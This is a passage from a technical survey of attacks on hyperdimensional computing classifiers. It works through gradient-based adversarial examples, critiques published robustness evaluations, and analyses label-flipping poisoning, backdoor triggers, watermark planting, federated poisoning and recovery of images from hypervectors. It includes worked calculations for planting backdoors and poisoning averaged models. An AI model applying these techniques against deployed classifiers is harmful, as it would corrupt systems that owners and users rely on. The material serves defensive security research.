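2. It calculates s(k), the cosine between H and each class hypervector C(k).
3. It turns the similarities into probabilities with a function called the softmax: p(k) = exp(s(k)) / Σ exp(s(m)), where the sum runs over all classes m.
4. It calculates a loss, −log p(t), which grows as the probability of the true class t falls.

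To find the effect of pixel j, the attacker goes back through the same steps and multiplies the slopes:

- from the loss to a similarity: p(k) − 1 for the true class, and p(k) for every other class
- from a similarity to a component: (Cᵢ(k)/‖C(k)‖ − s(k) Hᵢ/‖H‖) / ‖H‖
- from a component to a pixel: Bᵢⱼ · cos(2zᵢ + bᵢ)

Summing these products over all classes and components gives one number per pixel. If the number is positive, brightening the pixel increases the loss. The class hypervectors are constants in this calculation, so it doesn't matter that the designer built them by addition.

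The loss above is the usual choice for classifiers. For one of their three attacks, Barkam and colleagues give a simpler loss, which is the cosine between the query and a single class hypervector, minus 1.

### Three attacks on a two-pixel image

A classifier for two-pixel images with two classes is small enough to attack by hand. Suppose class A has one training image, (0.2, 0.8), and class B has one, (0.8, 0.4). With very long hypervectors, and ignoring the encoder's constant term, the similarity between two images a distance d apart is exp(−2d²). The image (0.45, 0.65) then has a similarity of 0.844 to A and 0.691 to B, so the classifier assigns it to A. The softmax gives A a probability of only 0.54, and the gradient of the loss is (0.84, −0.55).

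*RES-HD* and *Adversarial-HD* use the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which keeps only the signs of the gradient. With ε = 0.1, FGSM brightens the first pixel by 0.1 and darkens the second by 0.1. The new image, (0.55, 0.55), has a similarity of 0.691 to A and 0.844 to B, so the answer changes.

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) tries to change as few pixels as possible. For each pixel, the attacker calculates how brightening it would affect the probability of the desired class and the combined probability of the others. If the first would rise and the second would fall, the pixel's score is the product of the two rates of change, ignoring its sign. Otherwise, the score is zero. In the example, brightening the first pixel raises B's probability at a rate of 0.45, while brightening the second lowers it. The attacker therefore brightens only the first pixel, and an increase of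 0.09 is enough.

DeepFool searches for the shortest path to the boundary. The attacker treats the difference between two class scores as if it changed at a constant rate, calculates where it would reach zero, and moves there. If the predicted class hasn't changed, the attacker repeats the calculation from the new position. With more than two classes, the attacker moves toward the boundary with the smallest estimated distance. In the example, B's score is 0.153 below A's, and the gap shrinks by 2.17 per unit of distance in the steepest direction, so the estimated distance is 0.153/2.17 = 0.070. The true distance is 0.069, so a single step just crosses the boundary.

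| Attack | Altered image | Largest change to one pixel | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | (0.55, 0.55) | 0.10 | 0.141 |
| JSMA | (0.54, 0.65) | 0.09 | 0.090 |
| DeepFool | (0.509, 0.611) | 0.059 | 0.070 |

### The 2023 comparison

Barkam and colleagues compared their classifier with a three-layer convolutional network on MNIST, EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They attacked each model with images made from its own gradients. On MNIST, the hyperdimensional model's accuracy under attack was higher than the network's by these amounts:

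| Attack | Lead in percentage points |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 11.15 |
| DeepFool | 57.16 |
| JSMA | 20.19 |

The average of these three is 29.5 points, but the paper's abstract gives an average advantage of 19.9%. If that figure weights all three datasets and all three attacks equally, the advantage on EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST averaged about 15 points.

They also compared three encoders under FGSM. At ε = 0.1, accuracy was 21.34 points lower with a plain random projection than with the cosine and sine encoder, and 24.24 points lower with a projection followed by the sign step.

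This comparison probably favours the cosine and sine encoder. With the plain projection, the gradient of one class's lead over another is the same at every input, so a single FGSM step aimed at that lead is the strongest attack possible within ε. With the cosine and sine encoder, the gradient varies with the input, so a single step only roughly approximates the best attack.

Longer hypervectors also improved accuracy under FGSM. Increasing the number of components from 500 to 4,500 raised it by 2.56% in one example, for which the paper gives no ε, and by up to 30.77% at ε = 0.01. Barkam and colleagues conclude that length matters most when the changes are large, but the larger gain came at the smallest ε. Part of the gain may also be unrelated to the attacks, since very short random vectors make a classifier less accurate on ordinary images too.

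Longer hypervectors could still plausibly help. The random error in each similarity falls from about 0.045 with 500 components to 0.015 with 4,500. A white-box attacker can see and exploit these errors, so reducing them removes some of the easiest attacks. The benefit should level off as the model approaches the boundary set by its kernel.

### Unequal attacks

Barkam and colleagues tried to make the FGSM comparison fair by using ε = 0.01 for the hyperdimensional model and ε = 0.03 for the neural network, values they judged to produce equivalent noise. They attribute the stronger noise on the hyperdimensional side to the encoder. But FGSM uses only the gradient's sign and changes each pixel by exactly ε unless the gradient there is zero, so the amount of noise hardly depends on the model. On a common brightness scale, changing all 784 pixels gives an L2 distance of 0.28 at ε = 0.01 and 0.84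 at ε = 0.03. The distance at ε = 0.03 would fall to 0.28 only if the network's gradient were zero at eight of every nine pixels.

The two budgets may differ only because the images were scaled differently. Many programs prepare MNIST images for a network by subtracting the average brightness and dividing by the standard deviation, which is about 0.31. If only the network received images prepared this way, its budget of 0.03 would equal about 0.009 on the original scale, almost the same as the hyperdimensional model's. Barkam and colleagues don't report the scale, so the network's images may have been changed by about as much as the hyperdimensional model's, or by about three times as much.

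The loss functions also differed. For the network, FGSM used the squared error, which depends on all the outputs. The loss printed for the hyperdimensional model contains only one class, so the attack can lower the input's similarity to that class without raising its similarity to any other. HDTest's search had the same weakness. An attack that reduced the margin between that class and the next most similar one would probably be more effective.

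The DeepFool result is also hard to interpret. Standard DeepFool has no size limit and continues until the model's answer changes, so researchers normally compare how far it has to move the inputs. After the attack, the hyperdimensional model's accuracy was 57.16 percentage points above the network's, so it must still have classified at least 57.16% of the images correctly. Either Barkam and colleagues limited the attack, or it often failed to find a decision boundary even though one certainly exists.

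### Transfer from the network

Barkam and colleagues also tested the hyperdimensional classifier on MNIST images made to fool the neural network. These images fooled it less often than images made from its own gradients, with a success rate 5.8% lower for FGSM, 12.5% lower for DeepFool and 4.1% lower for JSMA. The researchers give no figures for the reverse test, in which the network would classify images made to fool the hyperdimensional classifier.

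The paper's introduction describes the same transfer more favourably, reporting a success rate under 5% and calling this proof of inherent robustness. If both statements are true and the differences are in percentage points, the white-box attacks succeeded less than 11% of the time with FGSM, 18% with DeepFool and 10% with JSMA, which would suggest that the attacks were weak. If the introduction is wrong, transfer may have been quite effective, since the white-box and transferred attacks could both have had high success rates that differed only slightly.

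### Signs of gradient masking

Barkam and colleagues attribute their model's advantage to its periodic encoder, which they say makes gradient attacks less successful. In the shorter of their two papers, they call such attacks "relatively unsuccessful" for this reason. They say DeepFool did better because it does not rely on gradients, but they also describe it as calculating gradients in much the same way as FGSM.

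An encoder that defeats gradient attacks can still leave the classifier vulnerable. In gradient masking, the gradient doesn't lead the attack to nearby adversarial examples, but another method can still find them. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that masking can stop gradient attacks without reducing the number of adversarial examples.

A periodic encoder can cause gradient masking if its weights are large. With weights drawn from a standard normal distribution, as published, changing all 784 pixels by ε shifts zᵢ by about 28ε and the angle 2zᵢ + bᵢ by about 56ε radians. At ε = 0.01 the angle shifts by 32°, so the slope at the starting point still helps predict the component's new value. At ε = 0.1 the shift is 321°, almost a full turn, and the slope is of little use for that prediction.

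The weights or the images were probably scaled down, though. With pixels between 0 and 1 and weights this large, two images that differ by 0.5 in only 40 pixels would have a similarity of exp(−20), about 2 in a billion, and the classifier could hardly recognise anything. With weights a tenth as large, an FGSM step at ε = 0.1 would change the angle by only 32°. The amount of masking therefore depends on the scaling, which the paper doesn't give.

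Flat regions around the training images can also cause errors in an attack. Yeung, Errahmouni Barkam and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz-based robustness estimation for hyperdimensional learning*, studied a closely related encoder and found that the gradient tends to be close to zero near stored examples. DeepFool divides the difference in class scores by the gradient at each step, so near these examples it greatly overestimates the distance to the boundary.

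They propose dividing by the steepest slope the score difference can have anywhere, which gives a distance within which the answer cannot change. In practice the steepest slope is hard to find, so they also derive a more cautious limit from the encoder. For the two-pixel classifier, the author's calculation gives these distances from A's training image to the boundary:

| Method | Distance |
|---|---|
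| DeepFool's first estimate | 0.63 |
| True distance | 0.36 |
| Guaranteed by the cautious limit | 0.28 |

Doubling the weights would not change the true distance, but it would raise DeepFool's first estimate to 5.5, about fifteen times too large.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list five signs that gradients may be misleading an attack. The 2023 comparison gives a mixed picture:

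| Warning sign | Evidence from Barkam and colleagues |
|---|---|
| One large step does more damage than many small ones | No sign of this: DeepFool, which takes repeated steps, did the most damage to the hyperdimensional model |
| Black-box attacks do more damage than white-box ones | No sign of this in transfer from the network, but they tried no query attack |
| An attack without a size limit leaves some answers unchanged | Present, unless they limited DeepFool |
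| Random changes succeed where the gradient fails | Not tested |
| A larger budget does not raise the success rate | They tested budgets only up to 0.1 |

Testing the attack with a much larger budget would have been a useful check. At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If many images are still classified correctly at that budget, the attack is failing to find changes that would fool the classifier.

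Limited arithmetic precision can mask gradients, but it is unlikely to do so here. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found that it caused zero gradients in networks that read voting ballots, after training had pushed the networks' confidence to 100%. A softmax over ten cosines cannot reach such confidence, because the highest probability it can give a class is about 0.45, when the similarity is 1 to that class and −1 to the other nine.

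The absence of all five signs would not rule out gradient obfuscation. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers have come to use the list as a sufficient test, although it does not cover every case.

### Attacks fitted to the classifier

Attacks can fail against a vulnerable defence if its gradients are misleading. Athalye and colleagues examined nine published neural-network defences that were said to withstand white-box attackers, and found that seven relied on misleading gradients. They designed attacks for each of these seven, defeating six completely and one partly. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of the seven.

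Some of their methods carry over directly to hyperdimensional classifiers. Athalye and colleagues deal with steps that have no useful slope, such as taking the sign, by running the real model forwards and substituting a smooth function only when working backwards. They found that using the substitute in both directions made the attack much weaker or useless. For the encoder sign(Rx), with class hypervectors of +1 and −1, treating the sign step as if it had a slope of 1 gives

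gradient of the similarity to class k ≈ (1/D) Rᵀ C(k)

where Rᵀ is the projection matrix with its rows and columns exchanged. The attacker can calculate this list of 784 numbers for each class in advance and subtract one class's list from another's to attack the margin. For a graded brightness table, a straight line from V(0) to V(255) can supply the missing slope. Independent brightness vectors offer no such line, so the attacker has to calculate the effects of individual changes or search with queries. Dejonghe and Leroux already use a substitute slope to train their model, and an attacker could use the same one.

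When the model breaks ties at random, the attacker calculates the gradient for many random draws and follows the average, so that no single draw determines the direction. The evaluator should also classify each altered image many times and report how often the answer is wrong.

A sound test also includes attacks that don't use gradients. If Yang and Ren had tried only FGSM on their table-based classifier, it would have looked perfectly robust.

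Carlini and colleagues say that running standard attacks with their default settings is not enough, and that evaluators should work out which attack could defeat the particular design and then build it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) shows this process on thirteen defences: looking for possible weaknesses, writing a loss that targets them, choosing a method to minimise it, and revising both the loss and the method after each attempt. Barkam and colleagues adapted existing attacks to hypervectors, but they leave an attack designed around the mathematics of hyperdimensional computing to future work.

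Carlini and colleagues also expect a study to state what the attacker wants, knows and may change, and to assume that the attacker knows the design. Secret values are acceptable only if the owner can easily replace them and an attacker can't extract them through queries. A designer who relies on secret random hypervectors for protection would have to show that they meet both conditions.

Their checklist also includes simpler checks. One version, reproduced in a revised edition of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018), includes avoiding FGSM and plotting success rates against budgets. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) applies the checklist to a defence called SABRE. In SABRE's original evaluation, accuracy was higher after 100 small steps than after one FGSM step, the reverse of what a working attack should produce. That evaluation also lacked a test with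 random noise of the same size, as do most attack studies on hyperdimensional classifiers.

Random noise alone is unlikely to reveal rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a billion trials. Yeung and colleagues still relied on random noise when they checked their robustness estimates on real images of the digits 1 and 2.

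### Stronger tests on related models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested a standard hyperdimensional classifier in all these ways. The best evidence comes from two related kinds of model, and it supports opposite conclusions.

In *Achieving Certified Robustness for Brain-Inspired Low-Dimensional Computing Classifiers* (2023), Yang, Duan and colleagues attacked models that use much shorter, trained binary vectors. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small FGSM steps and keeps the total change to each pixel within ε. With up to 200 steps and ε = 0.02, or about five levels on the 0–255 brightness scale, the attack made undefended models misclassify every MNIST and Fashion-MNIST image they had classified correctly. The MNIST model's accuracy on unaltered images was about 93%.

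The same undefended models kept a high accuracy under random memory errors, as long as each memory cell had less than a 1% chance of failing in each clock cycle. A model can therefore pass the usual fault-injection test and still fail completely against small, deliberately chosen changes. The attack's 100% success rate also shows that binary components do not stop gradient attacks. But that rate may not apply to random vectors with 10,000 components, because the vectors tested had only 64 and were learned in training.

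The more favourable evidence comes from kernel machines. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compares them with neural networks on Fashion-MNIST, two sets of handwritten characters similar to MNIST, and two sets of colour photographs. It also tests random feature classifiers, which approximate a kernel by passing random projections through a fixed function. In these models, the weights for each class are a weighted sum of encoded training examples, as a class hypervector is. Yadav and colleagues chose that weighting by minimising a loss, not by bundling and retraining, so a standard hyperdimensional model with the same encoder could have a different boundary.

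Yadav and colleagues used the same budgets for every model and chose methods from AutoAttack, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes as a popular benchmark. AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a method that searches for the nearest boundary, and a search that doesn't use gradients. They also ran a separate black-box attack to check for gradient masking.

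Kernel machines were consistently more robust than networks with standard training. The gap reached 40 percentage points on tasks with several classes and 70 on tasks with two, although accuracy on unaltered images was nearly equal. The random feature classifiers generally became more robust as the number of features grew, except when the Laplacian kernel was combined with a squared-error loss. This trend agrees with Barkam and colleagues' result for longer hypervectors.

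Yadav and colleagues also estimated the smallest change that would cause a misclassification for 388 Fashion-MNIST images that all their models had classified correctly. For the median image, fooling a kernel machine with standard training took a larger change than fooling a fully connected network trained on adversarial examples. They suggest that kernel machines may have a flatter loss, which gives an attacker smaller gradients to follow. A flat loss can also prevent a gradient attack from finding nearby adversarial examples, so the result depends heavily on the gradient-free check.

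Yadav and colleagues cite earlier work that found kernel classifiers less robust. In a study by Wang, support vector machines were not robust with either a linear or a Gaussian kernel, and in one by Han and Rubinstein, robustness depended strongly on the kernel's smoothness. Yadav and colleagues attribute the better results of their own Gaussian models to proper tuning. Barkam and colleagues' claim is therefore plausible for long hypervectors with a well-tuned cosine encoder, but it has much less support for models that use brightness tables or binary components, which are more common on small devices.

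## Manipulating the training data

Many classifiers learn from data that outsiders supply, such as spam reports or readings from other people's sensors. Someone who can add or relabel training examples can mislead such a classifier without changing the inputs it later receives. How much damage they do depends largely on the training rule. One-pass training adds each example once, so a poisoned example counts no more than any other. Retraining adds an example again each time the model's prediction differs from its label, which can multiply the influence of a poisoned one. Calculations in this section without a named source are the author's own.

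### Wrong labels in a sum

Suppose that each class has 6,000 training images and that its score is the average similarity between the input and those images. An attacker wants the classifier to label an image as B, but the image scores 0.35 for its own class, A, and 0.30 for B. Each copy of the image that the attacker adds to B's training set has a similarity of 1 to the original, so about 460 copies raise B's score to 0.35. The attacker must therefore control about 7% of the images labelled B to change this one answer.

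Random mislabelling does even less. Let m(A) and m(B) be the average hypervectors of two equally large classes, and suppose someone swaps the labels of a random fraction a of each class:

m′(A) = (1 − a) m(A) + a m(B)

m′(B) = (1 − a) m(B) + a m(A)

m′(A) − m′(B) = (1 − 2a) (m(A) − m(B))

Randomly swapping a fraction a of the training labels between two classes shrinks the difference between the class averages but keeps its direction. If the two averages have equal lengths, the decision boundary depends only on that direction, so no answer changes until a reaches one half, apart from small chance effects that depend on which examples were swapped. Random bit flips also tend to cancel out. Flipping each bit with probability p multiplies the margin by 1 − 2p on average.

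Relabelling images in one direction does more harm than swapping the same number of labels between classes, because the classifier compares cosines. Suppose m(A) and m(B) have length 1 and a cosine of 0.2, and the attacker relabels a random 20% of A's images as B. A's average keeps its direction. B's average becomes (m(B) + 0.2 m(A))/1.2, and the image's average similarity to class B rises only from 0.30 to 0.308. But mixing dissimilar vectors shortens B's average to 0.88, and dividing by that length gives a cosine of 0.350, which removes the margin. If the attacker instead relabels 10% in each direction, both averages shorten equally and a margin of 0.043 remains.

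The resulting errors also go in one direction, with inputs from A classified as B. This suits an attacker who wants intrusions to pass as normal traffic and does not care about overall accuracy.

### Choosing which labels to flip

An attacker who can see the model can pick the most damaging examples to relabel. Each training example contributes to the length of the difference between the two class sums, C(A) − C(B), in proportion to its margin, and relabelling it reverses the sign of that contribution. If the attacker relabels 15% of the examples at random, 70% of the original difference remains. If those 15% have margins twice the average, only 1 − 2 × 0.15 × 2, or 40%, remains.

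Shrinking d would not by itself change any answers. But the selected examples are not typical of their class, so moving them also adds a component to d perpendicular to the original difference. This rotates the decision boundary, and it rotates more when less of the original difference is left.

Wang and Jiao, in *PoisonHD*, introduced an attack of this kind in 2022 and describe their study as the first on poisoning hyperdimensional models. The attack applies to tasks with two classes. According to the survey by Ma and colleagues, which shares an author with PoisonHD, it works as follows:

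1. Encode all the training examples and build the two class hypervectors.
2. Calculate each example's confidence, which is the absolute difference between its cosines with the two class hypervectors.
3. Rank the examples by confidence and flip the labels of those at the top.

When the class hypervectors have equal lengths, this confidence is the size of the margin in the derivation above, so the ranking puts the examples with the largest effect first. Using the absolute value is slightly inefficient, because examples that the model confidently gets wrong also rank high, and flipping their labels would help the model. *Outlier-oriented poisoning attack* uses a similar rule against conventional classifiers, relabelling the examples farthest from the decision boundary.

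Wang and Jiao tested PoisonHD on photographs of dogs and fish, on the handwritten digits 1 and 7, and on breast cancer records. Flipping 15% of the labels with PoisonHD lowered accuracy by up to 30%, and they report a significantly greater loss than with random flipping. This fits the derivation, in which random flips in both directions leave the boundary almost where it was. On a two-class task, a 30% loss would take an accurate classifier much of the way down to the accuracy of guessing.

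The attack assumes white-box access, but an attacker may not need the real item memory. Confidence depends mainly on how similar the training examples are to one another, which varies little between models with different random vectors. Someone who has the training data and knows the design could build a substitute model and would probably get a similar confidence ranking.

Wang and Jiao also propose a way to clean the data. The owner keeps a verified dataset that the attacker cannot reach, builds separate class hypervectors from it, and uses them to check the label of every example in the main training set. This reduced the loss of accuracy to less than 3%.

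PoisonHD is easy for this check to catch because it flips the labels of the clearest examples, which a second model is most likely to recognise as mislabelled. An attacker who expected the check could flip less clear examples instead, but each flipped label would have a smaller effect. The check also needs enough verified data to train a fairly good classifier, and an owner who has that much has less need for the untrusted data.

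### How retraining repeats a poisoned example

Retraining counts a correct classification of a mislabelled example as a mistake, so one false label can cause a correction on every pass.

In the earlier example, an attacker needed about 460 copies of an image to change its label under one-pass training. With retraining and a learning rate of 1, each copy on every pass raises B's score by 1/6,000 and lowers A's by the same amount. Ten copies would close the margin of 0.05 in about 15 passes. This assumes that no clean images push the boundary back, so the real number of passes is probably higher.

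Rules that scale each correction by distance give poisoned examples even more influence. Under the OnlineHD rule, the correction towards the labelled class is proportional to 1 minus the example's cosine similarity with that class. A deliberately mislabelled image with a cosine of 0.1 to its false class receives a weight of 0.9. A correctly labelled borderline image that the model misclassifies receives a weight of 0.4 if its cosine to its class is 0.6.

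### How a trigger accumulates in a class

A backdoor forms in a bundle when encoded images containing a trigger are added to it. Suppose the trigger is a white square of 25 pixels in a corner that is normally black, and the attacker puts it in 10% of the target class's own training images. Each class score is again an average similarity over 784 pixels.

When an input carries the trigger, those 25 pixels no longer match any clean training image. Every other class loses 25/784, or 0.032, from its score. The target class still gets a match from the 10% of its images that have the white square:

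0.1 × 25/784 ≈ 0.003

Poisoning therefore raises the target class's score on an input with the trigger by only 0.003. On clean inputs, it lowers the score by the same amount, because a tenth of the class's images have a white corner that the input lacks. This trigger can't change the classification of an input whose margin is 0.05. Even if every image in the target class carried the square, the increase would be only 0.032. With 10% of the images poisoned, the trigger would have to cover 392 pixels, half the image, to close that margin.

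Whether 0.003 matters depends on the margins, which may be small in one-pass models. *HDMark* (Poursiami, Tahmasivand et al., 2026), a paper on proving who owns a model, estimates that the class hypervectors of such models share over 90% of their energy, or squared length. The classes then differ only in the small remainder, so many inputs could lie close to a boundary.

In most backdoor attacks, the attacker adds the trigger to images from other classes and gives them the target's label. If a tenth of B's training images are relabelled images of A, the relabelling alone reduces a typical gap of 0.05 for inputs from A by a tenth, or 0.005. This is more than the trigger contributes, and it happens whether or not the input has a white corner. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) reports an extreme case outside hyperdimensional computing, in which the target class made up a small share of the data and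 the attack was effectively label flipping, succeeding equally often with and without the trigger. The paper also shows that flips aimed at a small class can go undetected in overall accuracy.

Retraining can separate the trigger from the rest of the image. Suppose the model misclassifies a relabelled image of A with a white corner, and later a similar clean image of A with a black corner:

1. The first correction adds the relabelled image to B and subtracts it from A.
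2. The second correction adds the clean image to A and subtracts it from B.
3. The digit itself largely cancels, and what remains is the white corner minus the black one, added to B and subtracted from A.

Each such pair of corrections shifts the comparison for a triggered input by (2 × 25/784) / 6,000, where 6,000 is the number of images in the class. Closing a margin of 0.05 takes about 4,700 pairs, or roughly eight passes if 600 poisoned images each cause one pair per pass. The same corrections push inputs with a black corner away from B, so accuracy on clean images need not fall.

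The attacker must balance influence on the model against the risk of detection. Triggered images with false labels gain influence through retraining, but Wang and Jiao's cleaning step could detect them. Correctly labeled triggered images from the target class would pass that step, but the model usually classifies them correctly, so retraining rarely repeats them.

### What theory for linear models adds

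With plain sums and fixed encodings, a hyperdimensional classifier is close to a linear model of the hypervectors, and two recent papers prove results about backdoors in linear models. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor. The attacker knows the number of training examples n, the greatest length R of any example, and some settings of the training procedure, but not the data itself. The attacker picks a random direction, which in a high-dimensional space is nearly orthogonal to all the data, and submits one very long example in that direction.

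If no clean example has a cosine of more than τ with this direction, and C is the weight that training gives to errors, the attack on a linear classifier works with high probability when the length r of the poisoned example satisfies

r > ½ (nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

For 12,000 hypervectors with 10,000 components, τ = 0.05 is a safe choice. With C = 1, the poisoned example must then be more than 600 times as long as any clean one. At test time, the attacker adds a multiple of the same vector to the input.

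Most hyperdimensional encoders limit both the length and the direction of the vectors an attacker can add to a class sum. After the sign step, every hypervector has the same length, and the components of a cosine encoding are bounded. The direction is limited because an encoded image is a sum of 784 pixel products, and the 25 products of a white square have a cosine of only about 0.18 with the whole. A plain random projection without the sign step doesn't limit length, because its output grows with the input. If the program doesn't check the range of sensor readings or rescale the hypervectors, one reading 600 times too large could count as much as 600 examples in a class sum.

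The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In experiments on data such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, Peinemann and colleagues reached a 100% success rate with much shorter poisoned examples. They did not study whether a filter for unusual data would detect these examples.

They also prove that poisoning a linear model leaves its outputs on clean data unchanged if the poisoned example lies in a direction in which clean data has no component. Pixels that are black in every digit nearly meet this condition. In a related result, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) show in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* that, for linear classifiers trained on two overlapping clouds of points, the most damaging trigger lies in the direction in which the data varies least. In their setup, the attacker adds a trigger of strength α to some examples from one class and relabels them.

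A stronger trigger in the training data is not always better for the attacker. For a squared-error loss, the model's response to the trigger has the form

response ≈ aα/(b + cα²), with positive constants a, b and c

It peaks at α = √(b/c) and then falls, while accuracy on clean data keeps improving. Under the other losses they consider, this happens because strongly marked examples become so easy to classify that they have little influence on training. Flynn and colleagues found the same pattern in a deep network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, with 5% of the training data poisoned and a 2-by-2-pixel trigger.

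Retraining also ignores examples that the model already classifies correctly, so a retrained hyperdimensional model might show a similar peak. One-pass training gives every example the same weight, so a model trained that way might not. Nobody appears to have tested either prediction.

### Responses planted as watermarks

Work on watermarks, which let an owner recognise a stolen copy of a model, provides direct evidence that hyperdimensional models can learn planted responses. In *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*, Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026) trained models to give secret, randomly chosen labels to 50 secret inputs. These triggers were synthetic geometric patterns for images and lists of random numbers for speech and motion data. The researchers repeated the triggers until they amounted to about 1% of the clean training data, then trained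 the models in the usual way, with 10,000 components.

Two models that use retraining, AdaptHD and OnlineHD, learned nearly all 50 triggers. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, spoken letters and human activity data, they gave the planted label to an average of 47.7 to 50 triggers. Accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by at most 0.58 percentage points. One-pass models gave the planted label to only 3.0 to 7.7 triggers, about as many as expected by chance.

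The method only adds examples to the training set, so an outsider who supplied 1% of the data could presumably do the same. But these triggers are whole inputs that look nothing like ordinary ones. A typical backdoor must work when a small pattern is added to a normal image, even though the rest of the image is still evidence for the true class. The experiment shows that a model can memorise planted answers to unusual inputs, which is easier.

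Further training on clean data did not remove the planted responses. Poursiami and colleagues gave AdaptHD and OnlineHD new examples amounting to 20% of the original training set. This turned the class hypervectors by 2° to 24°, yet the models still gave the planted label to at least 42 of 50 triggers on average. They attribute this to corrections from clean data lying almost at right angles to the triggers. When hardware faults from low voltage and a fast clock cut an AdaptHD model's accuracy on MNIST from 95% to 73%, 31 of the 50 triggers still worked.

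Blending the class hypervectors with ones built from clean data was more disruptive. On Fashion-MNIST, it reduced OnlineHD's working triggers from 48 to about 11, but lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points. Training a new model on clean inputs, with the old model's answers as labels, removed the planted responses from every kind of model tested, because ordinary inputs never trigger them.

The researchers also tried to plant a second set of 50 triggers in a model that was already trained. AdaptHD and OnlineHD learned 48 to 50 of these, while neural networks learned only 19 to 32. This suggests that hyperdimensional models learn planted responses more easily than neural networks do. The test was severe, though, because each trigger appeared 20 times, making 1,000 poisoned examples alongside about 1,200 clean images on MNIST. The speech and activity datasets are much smaller, so their poisoned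 examples outnumbered clean ones by about seven to one. This probably explains why accuracy on those datasets fell by 10 to 25 percentage points in three of the four cases.

### Why one-pass models resist, and what it costs to overcome

Poursiami and colleagues call the failure of one-pass models "superposition dilution". On MNIST, the 1% exposure means nine copies of each trigger in a class with about 4,320 clean images, so the copies add only about 9/4,320, or 0.002, to the trigger's score for its assigned class. If the clean images of another class resemble the trigger more than those of the assigned class do, by a margin larger than this, the model predicts the other class.

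Adding more copies can overcome the dilution but often lowers accuracy. The table shows results for one-pass models. The last three columns come from a second test in *HDMark*, which repeated the trigger method with five training runs per dataset. A run counts as a success if the number of planted answers would occur by chance less than once in a thousand cases.

| Dataset | Working triggers at 1% exposure, of 50 | Exposure needed for success | Successful runs in the second test | Accuracy lost, in percentage points | Predictions changed |
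|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.7 | 15% | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 4.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4.0 | more than 50% | 1 of 5 | 4.2 | 24.5% |
| Spoken letters | 3.0 | 7.5% | 5 of 5 | 0.6 | 2.6% |
| Human activity | 7.7 | 25% | 2 of 5 | 8.3 | 18.6% |

On MNIST, only 14 of 50 triggers need to work to prove ownership, which is a low standard for success. A backdoor that failed 72% of the time would hardly satisfy an attacker.

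*HDMark* itself uses a watermark that involves no training data. The model's owner generates a secret hypervector that is nearly orthogonal to everything else in the model, scales it to 1 to 5% of the length of the class hypervectors, and adds it to some of them and subtracts it from others. Across 12 combinations of dataset and training rule, accuracy changed by at most 0.05 percentage points, and at least 99.6% of predictions stayed the same. No input triggers the mark, so the owner can detect it only by reading the class hypervectors.

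Someone with write access could use the same arithmetic to plant a backdoor. They would set w to the normalised sum of the trigger's pixel products rather than choosing it at random, then add it to the target class and subtract it from the others. With the 25-pixel square, a strength of about 14% of the class hypervectors' length would close a margin of 0.05. Inputs with a black corner have almost no similarity to w, so their labels would rarely change.

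### Poisoning a model trained on many devices

In federated learning, several devices train on their own data and send only their models to a server, which combines them. With a hyperdimensional model, each device sends its class hypervectors, and the server typically averages them. A malicious participant can poison its local data, and *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of federated learning, describes poisoning as much more likely there than in central training.

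A malicious device can send the server any vector, so the encoder no longer limits the attack. Peinemann and colleagues cite a result by Blanchard and colleagues that whoever controls one term of a sum, and knows the others, can give the sum any value. The attacker has less power if the server first scales all contributions to the same length. Suppose nine honest devices out of ten send identical class hypervectors, and the tenth sends w for the target class and −w for the others. The 25-pixel trigger then closes margins of up to about 0.04, or up to about 0.09 if two of the ten devices are malicious.

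As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have poisoned a federated hyperdimensional model, or planted a small trigger pattern in normal inputs to any hyperdimensional model. *Beyond data poisoning in federated learning* (2025) instead uses hypervectors to produce poisoned data for neural networks. The attack reflects a hypervector so that its cosine similarity stays high, and the altered data mislead the networks even when the server combines models using a method meant to withstand malicious devices.

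Work on federated hyperdimensional models has concentrated on transmission errors and privacy. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Differentially Private Hyperdimensional Computing* (2024) includes malicious participants among its threats, but considers only the risk that they could reconstruct other people's training data or find out whose data the model used.

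## Recovering inputs and copying the model

Devices that train a model together often exchange hypervectors instead of raw data. This doesn't necessarily keep the data private, because hyperdimensional operations are easy to undo. In the earlier example, multiplying a country's record by the vector for Currency returned Dollar. Similarly, multiplying an encoded image by the vector for a pixel's position returns that pixel's brightness. Calculations below without a named source are the author's own.

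### Reading an image from its hypervector

Khaleghi, Imani and Rosing (2020), in *Prive-HD*, were the first to study the method's privacy, by their own account. Their encoder multiplies each pixel's brightness xᵢ by a position hypervector Pᵢ of +1 and −1, and adds up the products:

H = Σ xᵢPᵢ

An attacker who knows the position hypervectors can recover pixel m by taking the inner product of H with Pₘ and dividing by D:

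(1/D) H·Pₘ = xₘ + Σ xᵢ(Pᵢ·Pₘ)/D, where the sum runs over all pixels i other than m

The first term is the brightness itself, because Pₘ·Pₘ equals D. The rest is crosstalk. Each factor (Pᵢ·Pₘ)/D is the cosine of two random hypervectors and has a standard deviation of 1/√D. The errors are independent, so their squares add up, and the total error is about

√(Σ xᵢ²)/√D = ‖x‖/√D

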